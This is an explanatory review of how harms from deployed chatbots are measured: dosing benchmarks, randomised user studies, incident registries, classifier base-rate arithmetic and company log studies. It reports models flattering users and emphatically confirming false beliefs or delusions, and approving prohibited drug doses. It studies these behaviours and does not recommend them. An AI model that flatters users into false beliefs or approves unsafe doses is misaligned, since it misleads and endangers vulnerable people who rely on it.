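# How harms from deployed language models are measured, and which domains are tractable to study

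## What counts as harm from a language model, and what it takes to measure it

A language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text to answer, continue, translate or summarise the text it receives. People rarely use the model by itself. A company combines it with other software, such as a chat window and filters that block certain requests, and releases the combined system to the public as a deployed system. The best-known example is OpenAI's ChatGPT. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts its weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025.

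Other software reaches a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text and receive the model's reply. A bot is a program that uses a model to post, reply or do one set job, usually under its own account or brand. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as setting a price or placing an order. The same model can be used in all of these ways. The difference matters for harm because a reply in a chat window has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent's order takes effect at once. The chat window also allows open-ended conversation, which can be about any subject and has no set task or answer key.

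Researchers use the word "harm" very broadly. The taxonomy in *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) includes private data in training text, carbon emissions, badly paid data labelling, stereotyped output, fraud and economic disruption. A catalogue can be that broad, but measurement requires a narrower definition. Here, harm means a loss or injury to a person, group or organisation that would not have happened, or would have been smaller, without the model. A researcher therefore has to show both that the loss or injury occurred and that the model caused it or made it worse.

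### From use to consequence

Harm from a chatbot happens in several steps. A person uses the system, the model produces an output, the person comes to believe or do something, and that belief or action has a bad effect, a good effect or none. For example, someone who took paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) a few hours ago and is still in pain might ask a chatbot whether another dose is safe. Different researchers have studied each step in this example, or a very similar one, and their numbers are largely unrelated.

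Surveys measure use rather than harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier. Most of those people may have been well served.

A model's output can be tested directly. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) assembled 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit. Two annotators used the limits on the drug labels to mark each proposed dose as permitted, prohibited or impossible to judge, and they agreed on 222 of the 230. Eight models then answered every question five times. Depending on the model, between 14.0% and 60.5% of the 114 prohibited doses were wrongly approved. GPT-4o-mini, for example, approved taking 2,000 mg twice a day, which stays within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg but is double the single-dose limit. Models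 with similar overall accuracy could differ widely in how often they approved prohibited doses. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had accuracies of 53.0% and 54.3%, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses and GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%.

A model's answers can be a poor guide to the decisions people make after consulting it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to consult one of three models or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of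 cases. People using those same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing what to do.

The transcripts explain part of the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, but users often left it out of their final answer. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring harm from tests of model outputs. Such tests may also overstate harm, since people who overlook good advice presumably overlook some bad advice as well.

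The last link is the consequence, and evidence for it tends to come from individual cases. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that controlled her seizures. Her death is clearly a harm, but the parents have to prove that it would not have happened without the schedule.

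A study can measure any one of these links and call the result harm. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for comparing models, defines harm as a random variable over a fixed set of prompts and estimates it by having three language models grade each response from 0 to 1. Some of the graders are also among the models being compared. The scores may well help a developer decide which responses to fix, but they are judgments of text and involve no users or observed consequences. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023 and found that most likewise looked at model outputs in isolation. Few studied people using a system, and few studied effects on society. Rauh and colleagues suggest this is partly because public APIs make outputs easy to test from outside.

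Some studies measure a model's behaviour separately from its effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It gives one score for how often a model uses manipulative techniques and another for how far participants' beliefs and behaviour change. A model could score high on the first measure without changing what participants believe or do.

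### Risk factors and incidents

These tests mostly detect risk factors, which are features of a model's output or of a conversation that make harm more likely but are not themselves harm. Examples include approving a double dose and flattering a user's mistaken belief. Risk factors deserve study, as high blood pressure does, and they are often all that anyone can observe. But it is a mistake to count them and report the total as a number of injuries.

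An incident is a reported event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines "AI incident" more strictly, as an event in which a system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard".

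In practice, incidents are classified more loosely than the definitions require, because whoever sorts the reports seldom knows what caused the harm. In May 2026 CBS News reported that the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19, were suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT presented kratom, a supplement, as safe to take with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Advice Allegedly Leads to Fatal Overdose* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public incident monitor, classes the case as an incident. Its AI-generated explanation first describes the outputs as "alleged to have directly contributed" to the death, then concludes a few lines later that the system's use "directly led to" it, although no court had established that.

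Not every record in a collection of incidents involves actual harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. In 336 of them, an agent running on generative AI took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The catalogue mixes failures in real use with demonstrations by security researchers, who show that an attack works without hurting anyone. Kumar and colleagues point out that the percentage reflects this mixture. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents do harm, or even what share of their failures do harm.

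### Rates and effects

The 24% figure lacks a suitable denominator, meaning the total number of conversations, users or decisions among which the harmful ones are counted. Dividing the harmful cases by that total gives a rate. An effect, by contrast, is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or market without the model, or with another one.

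The rate of harm among a chatbot's users can differ from the harm the chatbot causes. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about taking another dose of a medicine, and 30 of them go on to take too much, a rate of 3%. If 25 would have taken too much anyway, because they misread the packet or lost count, the chatbot caused five extra overdoses, an effect of half a percentage point. If 40 would have done so, the chatbot prevented ten overdoses, though the rate is still 3%. The total harm is the number of people exposed multiplied by the average effect on each, so it can't be calculated from the rate alone.

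A count of incidents alone is even less informative. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents rises when journalists pay more attention, when more people use the systems, or when each use becomes more dangerous, and that the count cannot separate these causes. For example, they estimate that US conversations in which a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm grew from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the system encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number that went wrong therefore rose, even though the share fell from about 60% to about a third.

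Those estimates are rough. They apply OpenAI's published percentages to every other company's chatbot, and when the researchers simulated the uncertainty in their figures, only 58.6% of runs favored the interpretation "more exposure, less harm per conversation". The estimates also count bad replies, which are a risk factor by the definition above. They cannot show how many people injured themselves, or how many would have done so without a chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation, writing that a full analysis has to subtract any harm the systems avert.

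The experiment by Bean and colleagues has the opposite strengths. Participants were randomly assigned to receive a model or not, so the difference between the groups can be attributed to the model. The control group could use a search engine, so the experiment measures the effect relative to what people would otherwise do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this kind of comparison an uplift study, and use "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models and other technologies. The result depends on the baseline, since a chatbot that looks harmless compared with a search engine may look harmful compared with a pharmacist. The experiment can't show how often real patients make mistakes after consulting a chatbot, because doctors chose its ten scenarios and the participants were not ill.

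### Six conditions for measurement

Bengio and colleagues conclude that, for most risks, there is still only limited systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are. The examples so far suggest reasons for this and six conditions that make a harm measurable.

1. Somebody records the outcome. A shop's till records each sale of paracetamol, but nothing records how many tablets the buyer takes after a chat at midnight.
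2. People agree beforehand on what is right and wrong. A drug label states a limit in milligrams, and no such label exists for advice on whether to leave a spouse.
3. The researcher knows the denominator. Mengesha and colleagues had to piece theirs together from web-traffic shares, user counts and one company's percentages.
4. The researcher can assign exposure. Bean and colleagues could let chance decide who consulted a model, which nobody could decently do with a chatbot suspected of encouraging self-harm.
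5. The delay between exposure and outcome is short. An overdose shows itself within days, whereas *Position* (2026), a paper on designing models for their users' well-being, describes reliance and withdrawal that mount over weeks and that a test of a single session will miss.
6. Outsiders have access. Anyone with an API account can put dosing questions to GPT-4o-mini, but a researcher outside OpenAI cannot search ChatGPT's conversations for people who acted on the answers.

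Few areas of use meet all six conditions, and a study can meet several while missing the most important one. The dosing benchmark has an excellent answer key, open access and a known number of questions. But it has no outcome, and its denominator consists of questions the researchers selected, so even a perfect score could not show how often real users receive a dangerous answer. A domain is tractable if it meets most of the conditions. Open-ended conversation meets few of them, and serious harm is also hard to study there because it is rare among so many conversations. Economic decisions seem to meet many more, which was the basis of a 2023 argument for concentrating safety research there. But tractability doesn't indicate how important a domain is. Researchers may get precise answers about prices while the worst injuries happen in private conversations they cannot see.

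Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of the chain. Companies' own records cover huge numbers of conversations but generally don't show what happened afterwards. Case reports, lawsuits and incident databases start from an injury and work backwards. Experiments and surveys with people measure beliefs and decisions, tests through APIs measure outputs, and observation of bots shows what models do in public. In economic experiments, a model sets a price or makes a purchase, and the researcher can record the consequence as a sum of money.

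## Why evidence on open-ended conversation is thin

Ordinary chat does badly on all six conditions for measurement: recorded outcomes, agreed answers, a known denominator, assignable exposure, short delays and access for outsiders. Some of the obstacles come from secrecy or cost, but others would remain even if every company gave outsiders access to its logs.

### No answer key

Chatbot replies were already hard to judge before ChatGPT. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, which is about an earlier generation of chatbots built for small talk, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) called safety ill-defined because ideas of safe language differ between cultures and between people, and change over time. The meaning of a reply also depends on what came before it. "I agree with you!" is harmless after a remark about the weather but not after a hateful one. They thought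 bad advice in an emergency was a clearer case, since it often does measurable damage such as physical injury.

Even in emergencies, experts disagree about what a chatbot should write. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same rubric to score 360 model replies about mental health on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give each reply much the same score and close to 0 when the score depends mostly on who is rating. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, probably because they tolerate different amounts of risk and differ on how directive a model should be. A larger panel would average their scores but not resolve the disagreement.

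Narrower questions seem to produce more agreement among raters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested a rubric that covers only how chatbots handle suicide risk, with ratings such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". When a language model joined the clinicians as an extra rater, reliability was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who marked replies as desirable or undesirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. These statistics are on different scales, so they can only be compared loosely.

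### Safe for one user, harmful to another

The same advice can also carry different risks for different people. Fasting for a day may not harm a healthy adult, but it may put someone who takes insulin in hospital. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters in *Safe for Whom?* (2025).

Researchers collected about 2,700 Reddit posts on health and personal finance, used language models to turn the requests for advice into general questions, and kept six questions on each of eight themes, such as managing debt. Professionals in healthcare and finance then wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, for example a low income, few friends and a chronic illness. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the client. OpenAI's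 o3 then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the client in the profile.

The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user and 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability. For clients with medium vulnerability, scores stayed about the same for financial advice but fell to 4 for health advice. For highly vulnerable clients, scores fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for all three models in both fields.

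Users might close this gap by describing themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the questions included one, three or five facts about the client. One version used the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant to safe advice, and the other used the facts that regular chatbot users thought they would be most likely to mention. Scores did not differ significantly between the two versions, partly because the rankings overlapped heavily. With more facts in the question, the score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user.

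The exact numbers deserve little weight. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against human experts, and o3 might mark down almost any advice after reading about illness and debt. They also used only three profiles at each level of vulnerability for each theme, and no real person acted on the answers. But the direction of the result is plausible, and that is a problem for anyone who scores transcripts, because a transcript often leaves out the facts that made the advice dangerous.

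### Harm that builds over time

Some of the worst outcomes develop over many exchanges, so scoring a single reply can miss them. Clinicians have described users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article, argues that most safety tests are badly suited to such cases because they score the end of a scripted exchange of one or a few turns. Harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. One of the article's examples is a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A user can also start sleeping badly, using the chatbot compulsively or withdrawing from other people even when no reply looks unsafe.

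Morrin and colleagues want researchers to judge how a whole conversation develops by recording when a model first confirms a delusion, whether it continues to offer help, and how many turns pass before the first sign of high risk. The length of a conversation can itself matter. They cite an OpenAI test of up to 40 turns in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version was steadier. Their evidence that users drift comes largely from clinical accounts and news reports, so it is much stronger evidence that long conversations can go wrong than of how often they do.

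Newer tests are only slightly longer. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten models on 809 measures of behaviour in 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated users. OpenAI describes recognising risk that becomes clear only over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge", since the signs may be subtle and spread across many messages.

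Even a complete transcript doesn't show what happens after the user stops typing. Someone who acts on a chatbot's advice and regrets it a month later has little reason to tell the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues also point out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. They therefore propose asking users after a conversation how certain they feel and whether they would still consider evidence against their belief, and then tracking their sleep and behaviour. Chat logs don't contain this information.

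Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not can also mislead, because distressed people may seek chatbots out. Suppose that 10,000 people in a town of 100,000 are in distress. Half of them turn to a chatbot for support, as do a tenth of everyone else. Over the next year, 2% of the distressed people and 0.1% of the others reach a crisis, and the chatbot makes no difference to either group. The 14,000 users will have 109 crises (0.78%) and the 86,000 non-users will have 181 (0.21%). The users' rate is nearly four times as high even though the chatbot harmed nobody, and the same pattern could hide a real benefit.

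Researchers could resolve some of this if they had the conversations, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so companies have good reasons not to share the transcripts. Privacy also limits the companies' own researchers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, was restricted to analysing individual transcripts. Some users donate their conversations to research, but nobody knows how closely these resemble the rest.

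### Testing the model and testing people who use it

Outsiders who lack conversation logs mostly test models without human users. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why such tests miss harms that develop as a person interacts with a chatbot. Most of the tests score one reply at a time and assume that all users are alike, even though models adjust their replies to signs of who is writing. They also measure the model's abilities, although the harm is a change in the person.

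The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues suggests that testing a model alone may predict little about how well people do when they use it. Bean and colleagues gave the models the full scenarios and also scored them on 236 questions in the style of a medical licensing exam, covering the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Across scenarios, exam scores and human results were largely uncorrelated, and simulated users predicted the human results only weakly. Small differences in wording could also change the advice people received. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

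One explanation, from *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), is that a benchmark case is a finished description, in which someone has already decided which symptoms matter and put them into words. Doctors do that work with their patients when they take a history, but a chatbot's user has to do much of it alone. Much of a diagnosis depends on the history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their final diagnosis in 66 cases.

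A model-only test can also score a model too low. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to the test format, which made the model reply with a single letter from A to D. More natural interaction raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. The study warns against concluding that natural conversation solves the problem. Its result is consistent with a more modest reading, that model-only scores can be too high or too low and no standard adjustment converts them into results for people. Ibrahim and colleagues still see a use for inexpensive tests, because a test for a particular behaviour becomes informative once an experiment with people has linked that behaviour to a particular effect.

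### The arithmetic of rare events

Serious harm is rare, so it is hard to count even with full access to the logs. A company can't have people read every conversation, so it uses a classifier, a program that marks each one as harmful or harmless. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it marks as harmless.

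Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,300 is harmful, roughly the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would then sort a million conversations like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 692 | 77 | 769 |
| Harmless | 9,992 | 989,239 | 999,231 |
| Total | 10,684 | 989,316 | 1,000,000 |

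The classifier flags about 10,700 conversations, of which only about 690, or 6.5%, are harmful. Specificity would have to reach about 99.93% for half of the flags to be correct. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its figures, noting that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the classifier is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

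true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.010684 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00077, or 1 in 1,300, which is correct. But the researcher has to know the specificity almost exactly. If they believe it is 98.9% when it is really 99%, the estimate becomes minus 355 harmful conversations per million, which is impossible, so in practice they would have to report zero. If they believe it is 99.1%, the estimate is about 1,890 per million, two and a half times the true rate.

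Measuring specificity that precisely requires a lot of labelling. Checking the classifier on 1,000 harmless conversations leaves a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, eight times the rate the researcher is trying to measure. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value would take about two million conversations. Lee and colleagues also assume that human labels are correct and that any disagreement has been resolved, which are strong assumptions given the experiment with the psychiatrists.

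Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that using one set of judge error rates for several models can systematically bias the comparison if the judge's actual error rates differ between models. In the example, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the judge's specificity would make one of two equally safe models appear to have about 1,100 more harmful conversations per million than the other.

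Human reviewers can read the 10,700 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, but they will still miss the 77 harmful conversations that the classifier did not flag. Those are about one in 13,000 of the unflagged conversations, so finding them by reading at random would take a very long time. Even a perfect count of harmful conversations would not show how many people were involved. If the million conversations came from 50,000 people, the 769 harmful ones could belong to 769 different users (1 in 65) or to about 77 users with ten each (1 in 650).

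Rare faults are also hard to find in tests before release. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 test conversations, but it would appear about 1,000 times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

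A randomised trial avoids the classifier if it counts injuries directly, but it needs enough injuries to compare. Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of some serious injury from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is then

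n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. This comes to roughly 235,000 people in each arm, or 470,000 altogether, among whom the researchers would expect about 24 injuries in one arm and 47 in the other. Bean and colleagues had 1,298 participants. If the chatbot raised the risk by only half, to 1.5 in 10,000, each arm would need about 785,000.

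A trial that enrolls people at higher risk needs far fewer participants. If the risk doubled from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, about 2,300 people in each arm would be enough. But researchers would be least willing to expose these people to a chatbot they suspected of causing harm.

### What access and scale would solve

One reply is that these obstacles are practical ones of access and scale. Medicine has long studied rare and delayed harms. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, that patients donate transcripts with consent, and that researchers link these to health records showing hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. They call this approach "methodologically unremarkable" and expect it to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes".

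The reply is convincing for several of the obstacles. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The company samples its own logs, has a language model label the sample, and checks the labels against human judgments. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction for labeling errors once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The system has run for more than a year. It measures exposure rather than injury, but it shows that a company with logs and a written policy can measure rare events.

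Scale also makes the trial feasible. Its 470,000 participants would be about 0.06% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and OpenAI could randomly give half of them a different version of the model. Random assignment would keep distressed people's tendency to choose chatbots from skewing the results, and linked health records would show consequences that appear weeks later. Regulation might give researchers some of the access they need. Kempermann and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the Digital Services Act would let approved researchers study individual users' interactions.

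More data would help less with the lack of agreement about which replies are good. When the outcome is plainly bad, such as an overdose, researchers can count cases in linked records without needing psychiatrists to agree on how the chatbot should have replied. But no register shows whether someone was right to leave a marriage on a chatbot's advice, or holds a belief a little too firmly after months of flattery, and people would disagree about whether these were harms at all.

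It is also hard to know how people would have fared without chatbots. A company can compare two versions of its own chatbot, but it can't easily keep a control group off chatbots altogether, because anyone it shuts out can use a competitor's. Comparing versions would show which one does more harm, but not how much harm either does. Long studies also risk describing products that people no longer use. Bean and colleagues, for example, published results in February 2026 on models from 2024.

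## What companies' records of conversations show

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies of their own users' chats. These records give researchers a real total from which to calculate rates, but nearly everything researchers count in them is a risk factor rather than a harm itself.

### Studying chats without reading them

*Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes how Anthropic studies its users' chats without having staff read them. Clio is a five-step system in which language models read the conversations and human analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

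1. Clio records several features of each conversation. It computes some directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a language model answers a question, such as what task the user wants done, under instructions to leave out private details.
2. Another program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It places a fixed number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until little changes.
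3. A language model looks at a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
4. Clio arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy. Help with writing a dark comedy, for example, goes under help with writing.
5. Analysts browse the result on a map, which they can colour by another feature, such as how often Claude refused.

Clio also discards clusters from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, it recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information turned up in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

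The privacy protection relies on tests like this audit because mathematical guarantees are hard to apply to free text. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a careless version of the method on 3,000 artificial chats, about 60% of which contained planted traceable strings, such as fake email addresses. A program clustered the chats and summarised each cluster by quoting examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained a planted string, 50 had summaries that leaked at least one.

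Mehta then withheld every cluster with fewer than 25 conversations and masked anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a US postcode or a planted string. Nothing leaked from the remaining 32 clusters, but this offers limited reassurance because the filter was designed to match the planted strings. The filter would miss a description that identifies someone without a name or number. The test also provides little evidence about Clio, whose summaries are supposed to describe conversations without quoting them.

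Privacy safeguards that remove small clusters of conversations can hide rare harms, because rare problems are more likely to fall in those clusters. Mehta's safeguards removed 22 of 54 clusters. Companies can still count rare problems if a model grades each conversation separately before any clustering, as Anthropic did in its largest published study of this kind.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

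Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower its user:

- **Reality distortion:** the user could come away with false beliefs. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion.
- **Value judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to Claude. In a severe case, the user systematically relies on it to decide what is right.
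- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values. In a severe case, this covers many decisions in several areas of life.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. About 7.35% of the conversations, or roughly 110,000, remained. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. For moderate and severe grades, it also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted.

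| | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | about 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment distortion | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action distortion | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, which is why its figure for action distortion can exceed the one for severe potential.

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. In software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the share was below 1%. Reality distortion came mostly from flattery. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its agreement. Claude seldom invented the false belief. In cases of action distortion, users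 often asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged. Some regretted it immediately, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment because what a person values is rarely clear from a transcript. Someone who asks Claude to write a break-up message may be handing over a decision they would rather have made alone, or they may have decided weeks ago and want help with the wording. The transcript could look the same in both cases. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which could disempower the patient, though a good doctor never lets that happen.

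Even the signs in the last column don't establish harm as defined here, because the records don't show what would have happened without Claude. A person who arrives convinced that the neighbours are spying on them might have acted on that belief anyway. The signs are also probably an undercount, since a user has to reveal the effect in the same conversation, and most users who adopted a false belief went on believing it.

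The grading is also less certain than the sample size suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of human grades. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a program that graded every conversation "mild" would meet it except where the human grade was "severe". The standard also counts a severe case graded as moderate as agreement, though the headline rates depend on telling the two apart. The screening model also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise.

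In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only for conversations that showed signs of distorted actions or value judgments, and those signs often included regret.

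Developers use human ratings to train models, so Sharma and colleagues tested one of the preference models that turn such ratings into a training signal. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer to each prompt. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers in general, so using the preference model neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse.

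The rated conversations also go back further than Anthropic's ordinary records, which it keeps for a limited time. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. That was soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise was gradual, and the people giving ratings may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may complain about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects.

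### Emotional use and signs of crisis

OpenAI has searched its logs for signs of emotional dependence. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. Five broad classifiers checked for themes such as loneliness and dependence. If one of these detected its theme, up to 20 narrower classifiers checked for specific behaviour, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name.

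The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day the researchers added that day's 1,000 heaviest users of the feature to a group of "power users" and followed them from then on. For comparison, they drew a random group of other voice users. The power users set off every classifier more often than the comparison group did, and some classifiers more than twice as often. About 6,000 power users remained after the researchers excluded people who spoke mostly in languages other than English. Even among these, emotional use varied widely. Most set off a typical classifier in less than 1% of their conversations or never, while a few set it off in more than half.

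An average over all users would hide that small group. Being in the group also doesn't show that ChatGPT made a person dependent. Over the three months of the study, most power users' emotional use stayed level or fell, and a minority's rose. The logs lacked even basic details such as users' gender, and Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in the person's life, such as a bereavement, had caused the rise.

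Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users through a pop-up and got 4,076 responses. For about 400 respondents, they could compare the answers with classifier results. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also had more emotional conversations, which suggests that the classifiers pick up something real. But this evidence is limited because respondents chose to take part, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, although voice mode had started out on phones.

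Phang and colleagues ran their randomised trial on paid volunteers rather than ordinary users, partly because they thought that users should know about, and agree to, any experiment on their emotional well-being. The need for consent is therefore another constraint on the very large trials that ChatGPT's user numbers would otherwise allow.

OpenAI's best-known figures concern people in crisis. In October 2025, it estimated that among people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Bauschard, in *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US*, applied the suicide figure to 700 million weekly users and got about 1.05 million people. The same calculation for psychosis or mania gives about 490,000.

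These are rates among users, so they don't show what effect ChatGPT had. Because the rates are so low, small classifier errors can change the totals a lot.

The rate reported for a behaviour also depends on whether the company counts users, messages or conversations. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. Neither figure can be compared directly with Anthropic's rates, which are shares of conversations.

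More recently, OpenAI reported that giving its models short summaries of safety-related context improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm, and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. These figures measure the model's replies in OpenAI's tests, so they don't show whether fewer users come to harm.

### Scoring replies instead of users

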